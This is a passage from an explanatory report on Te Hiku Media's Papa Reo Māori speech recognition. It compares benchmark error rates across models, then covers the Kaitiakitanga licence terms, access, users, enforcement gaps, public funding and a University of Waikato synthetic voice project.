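Te Hiku set the test itself, so the fall from 27 to 10 percent is decent evidence of progress towards its own goals but weaker evidence of a lead over rivals, even if everyone involved is honest. Its training data and test recordings both draw on its archive, so its model has had more training on voices and place names like those in the test. The transcripts also follow Te Hiku's own rules for spelling and numbers, so a rival that writes "10" where the rules require a word is marked wrong, although a reader would hardly notice the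 difference.

### Newer models from other developers

Other companies' results on Māori have improved since Te Hiku's tests. Almost all the published accuracy figures are based on the FLEURS benchmark, and many come from developers testing their own products.

The lowest published error rate is 15.6 percent for Scribe v1, a commercial recogniser made by ElevenLabs, in a table on the company's page *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*. The top of the same page advertises 3.1 percent on the same test. The two figures can't both be right for the same model, and the table is more believable because it gives Māori figures for several systems. *FireRedAudio* (2026), a paper on an audio model of that name, reports 17.81 percent for its own model. It reports 33.13 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, so general-purpose models can evidently still be weak at Māori.

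Singh and colleagues tested several models that anyone can download. The larger of the two sizes of Omnilingual, Meta's newest model, made slightly more word errors than the version of Whisper the researchers had fine-tuned.

| System | Māori word error rate (percent) | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v1 | 15.6 | ElevenLabs (its own model) |
| FireRedAudio | 17.81 | *FireRedAudio* (its own model) |
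| BuzzASR | 19.73 | Singh and colleagues (their own model) |
| Omnilingual, large | 22.42 | Singh and colleagues |
| MMS | 25.09 | Singh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 26.89 | *FireRedAudio* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.13 | *FireRedAudio* |
| Whisper large-v3 | 36.5 | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper large-v3 | 40.05 | Singh and colleagues |
| Gemini Flash 2 | 42.3 | ElevenLabs |

Whisper large-v3 appears twice in the table, with scores 3.5 points apart. The model is the same, so the difference must come from how the two groups tested it. Singh and colleagues added recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer speech, for the languages it covers. Groups can also differ in how they treat punctuation and spelling, and in the settings they use to run a model. The table's ranking of systems with similar scores is therefore unreliable.

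Results also depend on how errors are counted. Some researchers prefer the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, because word length varies so much between languages. By this measure, the large Omnilingual model does best in Singh and colleagues' Māori test, at 7.82 percent, while BuzzASR, at 10.06 percent, falls behind MMS and both sizes of Omnilingual. Meta says that Omnilingual has a character error rate below 10 percent in 78 percent of the more than 1,600 languages it covers, and Māori is among them in this outside test. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates, since one wrong letter makes a whole word count as an error. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) gives Whisper a Māori character error rate of 13.4 percent, which a reader could easily mistake for a much better result than the 36.5 percent word error rate in ElevenLabs' table.

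BuzzASR also had an advantage in its test. Singh and colleagues trained it on one part of FLEURS and tested it on another, so it had already learned from the same kind of read speech. They acknowledge that this may explain some of its gain over other models.

### Whether Papa Reo is still ahead

Te Hiku's 10 percent is better than any result in the table, but it comes from a different test. The elders' conversations in Te Taumata may be harder to transcribe than carefully read sentences, while the official FLEURS transcripts contain mistakes that no recogniser should reproduce. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences on a given model's score, so subtracting 10 from Scribe's 15.6 does not give the size of Papa Reo's lead.

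Papa Reo does not appear in any of these newer comparisons. Te Hiku last published a test in May 2024, when its score on FLEURS was getting worse, and the best outside models have come out since. Papa Reo could well be behind on FLEURS by now. A general-purpose model is unlikely to have caught up on the speech of Far North elders, because Te Hiku has a lot of that speech and little is available elsewhere. These are guesses, as nobody appears to have published a test of all the systems on the same recordings. An approved user could send public recordings to the Papa Reo API and score the results, though Te Hiku's terms ban building datasets with it.

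There is even less outside evidence on bilingual speech, because FLEURS tests one language at a time. Singh and colleagues warn that models tuned to a single language, like theirs, may handle switching between languages worse than multilingual models do. Duncan and colleagues compared their model with outside models on the bilingual parts of Te Taumata, but Te Hiku ran that comparison itself, on recordings it keeps private, before the newer models came out.

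The University of Auckland's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound announced in *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) that it was working with Te Hiku to compare the software's transcripts with human ones. RNZ's release about its own partnership with Te Hiku also calls for a review of how accurately the tools handle dialects and names that are no longer in use. Such names are a hard test because speech recognition software has few chances to learn them. Neither organisation appears to have published results.

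## Who gets access and on what terms

Anyone who wants to test Papa Reo independently or build on it first needs Te Hiku Media's permission. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which is about a page long, sets out the conditions. Unlike an ordinary software licence, it is based on guardianship rather than ownership.

### The licence

The first condition for access is that the applicant's intentions fit tikanga and Māori values. Te Hiku judges each case without a checklist, so it can refuse a harmful use that nobody had thought of when the licence was written. However, applicants can't be sure beforehand which uses Te Hiku will accept, and the licence has no appeal procedure.

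Te Hiku also remains the guardian of the API. Users send in recordings and get results back, but they don't receive the model. Te Hiku does not appear to offer a download, apart from the software inside its phone apps. An IEEE Spectrum article, *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), could suggest otherwise because it says Te Hiku "released the model" under a Kaitiakitanga License.

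The licence then rules out certain uses. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, an article in the journal Science, lists them:

- surveillance
- tracking
- building Māori corpora (organised collections of text or speech)
- mining Māori data, which means running software over it to extract patterns
- anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

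The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) also mentions a ban on discrimination, which is not on Kukutai's list. Te Hiku may have added this ban later, since it calls the licence a work in progress. The last item on Kukutai's list is the broadest. For the principles, Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) refers readers to a set compiled by Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network.

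Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. That decision should follow the recording's tikanga. For example, a station with an interview of an elder who has since died might ask the family first. Under Te Hiku Media's licence for Rongo, the pronunciation app, learners who choose to share a recording instead make Te Hiku the recording's guardian. The API licence does not cover how long Te Hiku keeps submitted audio, although the separate agreement with users may.

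According to Kukutai, everyone who wants access to the API must sign that legally binding agreement and promise not to use the tools for any of the prohibited purposes. A court could more easily decide whether a company had broken a written promise not to build a Māori corpus than whether someone's intentions fitted tikanga. Te Hiku does not appear to have published the agreement, so it is unclear whether later changes to the licence bind users who signed an early version.

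### Applying for access

The API has no public application form or price list. The closest thing to these is the University of Otago's arrangement for Kaituhi, the transcription website that runs on the API. Research staff and students fill in a request form, get an approver to complete part of it, and agree to a privacy statement. Once the university has confirmed their membership, they log in with their university email address. Kaituhi is free for them, but the university does not mention whether it pays Te Hiku.

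In an October 2023 update to its page on the licence, Te Hiku Media said that its small team could not answer every request and that it gives priority to Indigenous communities, and to people and organisations committed to helping them revive their languages and cultures. The update covered interest in the licence generally, and Te Hiku has not published a separate order of priority for API applications. The same team presumably handles both, so a company with no link to language revival can probably expect to wait.

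Some organisations want to use the licence itself, which requires Te Hiku's approval. A government lab has that approval and made the licence its default for material containing Māori knowledge, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab embeds the licence wording in each image, report or video so that the conditions stay with the content when people copy it.

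### Known users

University researchers are the best-documented users. Linguists at the University of Canterbury wrote the NZILBB library to connect their own software to the API. The library is good evidence that they had working access, but not of how much they use it. *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (University of Auckland, 2025) describes a pronunciation tool that the university is developing in partnership with Te Hiku. The university's sound archive is also trying out the transcription tool on material including traditional chants, songs and recordings of varying quality, which are all harder to transcribe than a radio interview.

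Te Hiku also works with private companies. Scoop's *World-leading App To Train Teachers In Te Reo Māori* describes Reo Ora, an app that the Ministry of Education offered to teachers in the Bay of Plenty. The Rotorua company Salt + Tonic built the app with Te Hiku's transcription service, which let learners record themselves and see their words as text. The app dates from 2021, before the current bilingual model. Te Puni Kōkiri (2023), the Ministry of Māori Development, reported that it was helping Te Hiku and the TalkLink Trust explore a Māori voice for devices that speak for people who have difficulty speaking.

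The role of RNZ, the public broadcaster, is mainly to supply recordings. It signed an agreement with Te Hiku in December 2023. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive that looks after RNZ's historical recordings, then discussed the plan with Māori in an online meeting and in direct conversations with people and iwi. RNZ announced the result in September 2024. It already shared programmes with more than 60 partners, but this was the first time it had opened its archive for developing AI tools.

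The agreement has four conditions. Nobody may profit from access to the recordings. RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that it has already broadcast. Te Hiku may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings only in ways the parties have agreed to. The fourth condition is the accuracy review of dialects and old names. The first batch was selected from a collection that was already public.

If Te Hiku ever charged companies for the API, it would be earning money from a model trained partly on RNZ's recordings, and the parties would have to decide whether that broke the ban on profiting from access. RNZ also planned to use the API to make its online audio easier to search, but there is no public confirmation that it has started.

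Papa Reo began at Te Hiku, an iwi radio station, but there is limited evidence that other iwi stations use it. Te Hiku itself uses Kaituhi. Kukutai notes that tribal stations can upload programmes to Whare Kōrero, Te Hiku's media app, but they can do that without using speech recognition. No other iwi station has publicly described transcribing its archive with Papa Reo.

There is no evidence that Isentia, a media monitoring company, uses Papa Reo. In October 2023, Isentia began offering clients real-time English translation of Māori television and radio. *Language accessibility at the heart of speech recognition innovation* (Climent, 2023), Isentia's own announcement, credits AI and the company's Māori-speaking staff. Neither this announcement nor the press release on Scoop, *Language Accessibility Drives Speech Recognition Innovation From Isentia*, mentions Papa Reo or Te Hiku. Papa Reo's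 public tools do not include translation, and Isentia had other options, since OpenAI's Whisper could already transcribe Māori and translate it into English.

It is unclear whether Te Hiku would have approved the service. Isentia's corporate and government clients use it to follow chosen keywords across Māori programmes. Some people would call that ordinary press monitoring because the programmes are public, but others might call it tracking what Māori say about a company or ministry.

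### One recording, two purposes

Suppose an iwi radio station in another region has 500 hours of old interviews. It signs the agreement, sends the files to the API and gets back time-stamped captions. It corrects these and puts them on its website, where listeners can search for a grandparent's name and hear the passage. The station remains the guardian of the interviews and can let Te Hiku learn from all of them, none of them, or only those whose families agree.

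A software company could send in 500 hours of Māori broadcasts and get the same kind of captions, but store each piece of audio with its text. It would then have 500 hours of labelled speech, more than Te Hiku's volunteers recorded for its first model. The labels would contain Papa Reo's mistakes, but a model can still learn a lot from imperfect transcripts. The company could train a rival recogniser on this data and sell it to the stations whose programmes it had copied.

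Te Hiku Media's licence for Kaituhi allows the first use but bans the second: any attempt to use the site to build Māori datasets and language-processing models is a "direct violation". The two requests are technically identical, so Te Hiku has to tell them apart by asking applicants what they intend to do.

Some legitimate uses fall between these two. If the station later wanted to train a recogniser for its own dialect on the corrected transcripts, the ban, read literally, would prevent this, even though the station is the guardian of the recordings. Linguists, who routinely gather transcribed speech into corpora, have a similar problem. Te Hiku can presumably make exceptions in individual agreements, and its stated priorities suggest it would for an iwi station. Other iwi therefore depend on Te Hiku's goodwill to build their own tools from Papa Reo's output.

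### What Te Hiku can enforce

If the company broke its promise, Te Hiku could presumably cancel its access and sue, but it would first have to notice the breach. A sudden increase in recordings might look suspicious, though a station working through a large archive would produce the same pattern.

The agreement binds only the people who signed it. If Te Hiku published its transcripts on its website and a company that had not signed copied them, that company would not be breaching the agreement. Copyright might protect some of the material, but copyright normally belongs to an individual or an organisation, whereas Māori data sovereignty is about the rights of a group.

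New Zealand law does little to fill this gap. Kukutai points out that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She suggests that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence against misuse. The University of Waikato's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) also find gaps in the protection of Māori data, and note that the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights supports claims to such protection but creates no direct way to enforce them.

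Te Hiku has even less control over models trained on other data. TurboScribe's *Convert Maori Audio to Text* offers free Māori transcription in a web browser without requiring sign-up. An applicant Te Hiku rejected for planning to use its tools for surveillance could use TurboScribe or download Whisper instead. The ban on surveillance keeps Te Hiku's tools and its contributors' voices from being used for that purpose, which matters to Te Hiku as a guardian, but it can't prevent surveillance with other tools. The ban will also matter less to rejected applicants as other companies' Māori models improve.

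### Public money and closed tools

The government has committed $13 million to Papa Reo, but taxpayers can't inspect or copy the model. Two of the three other programmes supported by the same fund promised more openness in their statements on MBIE's page. TAIAO, the environmental programme, said it would build an open-source machine learning framework and an open repository of datasets, and in March 2024 it launched a software library called CapyMOA. Beyond Prediction promised research workflows that are "published, open and easily reused". The statements for Papa Reo and the aquaculture programme include no such promise, so Te Hiku has not broken a commitment by restricting access.

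Papa Reo doesn't appear to have broken its funder's rules on open access. MBIE's open research policy, *Kaupapahere Rangahau Tuwhera*, requires free access to peer-reviewed papers but not to data. MBIE's *Open access to research policy introduced* recommends that researchers share their data, with an exception for Indigenous data sovereignty. The policy applies to funding rounds from January 2023, more than three years after Papa Reo's award. Ayesha Verrall, then the research minister, told the NZ Herald that MBIE recommended openness for existing projects but did not require it. In reply to an information request, MBIE said it had no programme to monitor compliance, even with the mandatory part of the policy.

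The case for releasing the tools must therefore rest on their value to the public. Universities NZ, which represents the country's universities, argues that open research has more impact and speeds up innovation. With an open model, outsiders could check Te Hiku's accuracy figures, and other iwi could adapt the software to their own dialects without waiting for approval. The model would also remain available if Te Hiku lost its funding in 2027 and had to switch off its server. But Universities NZ also accepts that access should be only "as open as possible and as restricted as necessary", and treats Māori data sovereignty as part of the foundation of open research.

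Te Hiku Media argues in the licence that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods. It says that colonisation has held back their ability to innovate, and that simply opening up their tools and data would expose them to further colonisation. A company with thousands of processors and a sales team can do far more with a free download than a small radio station can.

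There is good evidence for part of this argument. OpenAI trained Whisper on Māori audio from the web, apparently without asking the speakers. Singh and colleagues made Whisper much more accurate in Māori with public recordings, so outside developers can clearly use Māori speech quickly once it is available. Jones told Chandran, who reported the 2023 Context article, that Te Hiku had also turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its own data.

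But Te Hiku has also benefited from open software. It built its first recogniser with Mozilla's free DeepSpeech software. Mahelona told Lee that NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo, had made the later model bilingual and added automatic punctuation. Without these tools, a station in Kaitaia would have found it much harder to compete with large companies. An iwi with a couple of good programmers might also benefit more from an open Papa Reo than the licence implies.

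Te Hiku's case for restricting access is strongest for the recordings, because thousands of people contributed them on the understanding that Te Hiku would look after them, and no one can withdraw a recording once it is online. The case is less clear for the model, which contains no recordings that a user could simply play back. But Te Hiku made the model from those recordings, and a company could build a product on it. The case is weakest for training code and evaluation scripts, which developers could use with their own data.

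Te Hiku could also meet some of the public's concerns without releasing its model to everyone. It could let a university run the newer rival models on its private test set and publish the scores, and it could give other iwi their own copies of the model under the same agreement. In 2023 it was in talks with other Indigenous communities about sharing its technology.

### The Waikato voice

Another Māori team, without a government grant like Papa Reo's, has also held back its work. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his master's student Kingsley Eng made a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. The University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice* praises the quality of Te Hiku's synthetic voice but calls it distinctly northern, and asks what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own. The dialects differ in vocabulary as well as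 accent. 1News' *What is real? What is not?* (2025) gives the example of "tupuna" and "tipuna", regional forms of the word for ancestor.

The team recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language teacher, reading from books and then from a list of sentences and rare words. This produced 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable speech. eSpeak NG, a free program, converted the text into a description of its sounds, using a trial set of Māori pronunciation rules that the team improved. The team trained three open-source speech systems and chose Piper, which gave the best results and can run on a computer without an internet connection.

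*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* reports a word error rate of 6.78 percent for the voice. For a synthetic voice, this normally measures how many words come out wrong when a person or a program transcribes its speech, so it isn't comparable with the error rate of a speech recogniser such as Te Hiku's. In another test, 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell the voice from recordings of her and were right 65 percent of the time. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so the imitation was good but not perfect.

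When the university announced the project in September 2025 in *A voice for the future* (2025), it expected the voice to be ready within a couple of months. In February 2026 the voice was still in testing but close to public release, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026). By May it was ready to use, but Keegan was not releasing it publicly. He was discussing its future with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi to which Katipa belongs. He said the voice is Katipa's under ordinary intellectual property rules, but from a Māori perspective it belongs to the group because it came to her from her ancestors. He wanted the iwi to be its guardians "rather than the university".

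Te Hiku started from a different position because it already belonged to five iwi and could name itself as guardian. That works well for recordings of Far North elders, but it is less straightforward for volunteers and RNZ interviewees from elsewhere, whose own iwi might also expect a say. Ngā Taonga's discussions with iwi about the RNZ archive partly addressed this concern, but the API licence still names only Te Hiku as guardian of the tool. Keegan's approach gives each dialect its own guardians, but requires a separate negotiation and model for each one. He hopes eventually to see large language models for individual iwi.

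The Waikato project also provides evidence on both sides of the argument about openness. One student and his supervisor built a convincing Māori voice from free software and under eight hours of speech, so open tools can benefit Māori who don't have a large company's resources. They still needed money, and Google gave the university a substantial sum, with no conditions or claim to ownership, which paid for Eng's work and Katipa's time. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of web hosting and computing power. The voice remains private, but Keegan has offered to help other iwi repeat the process.
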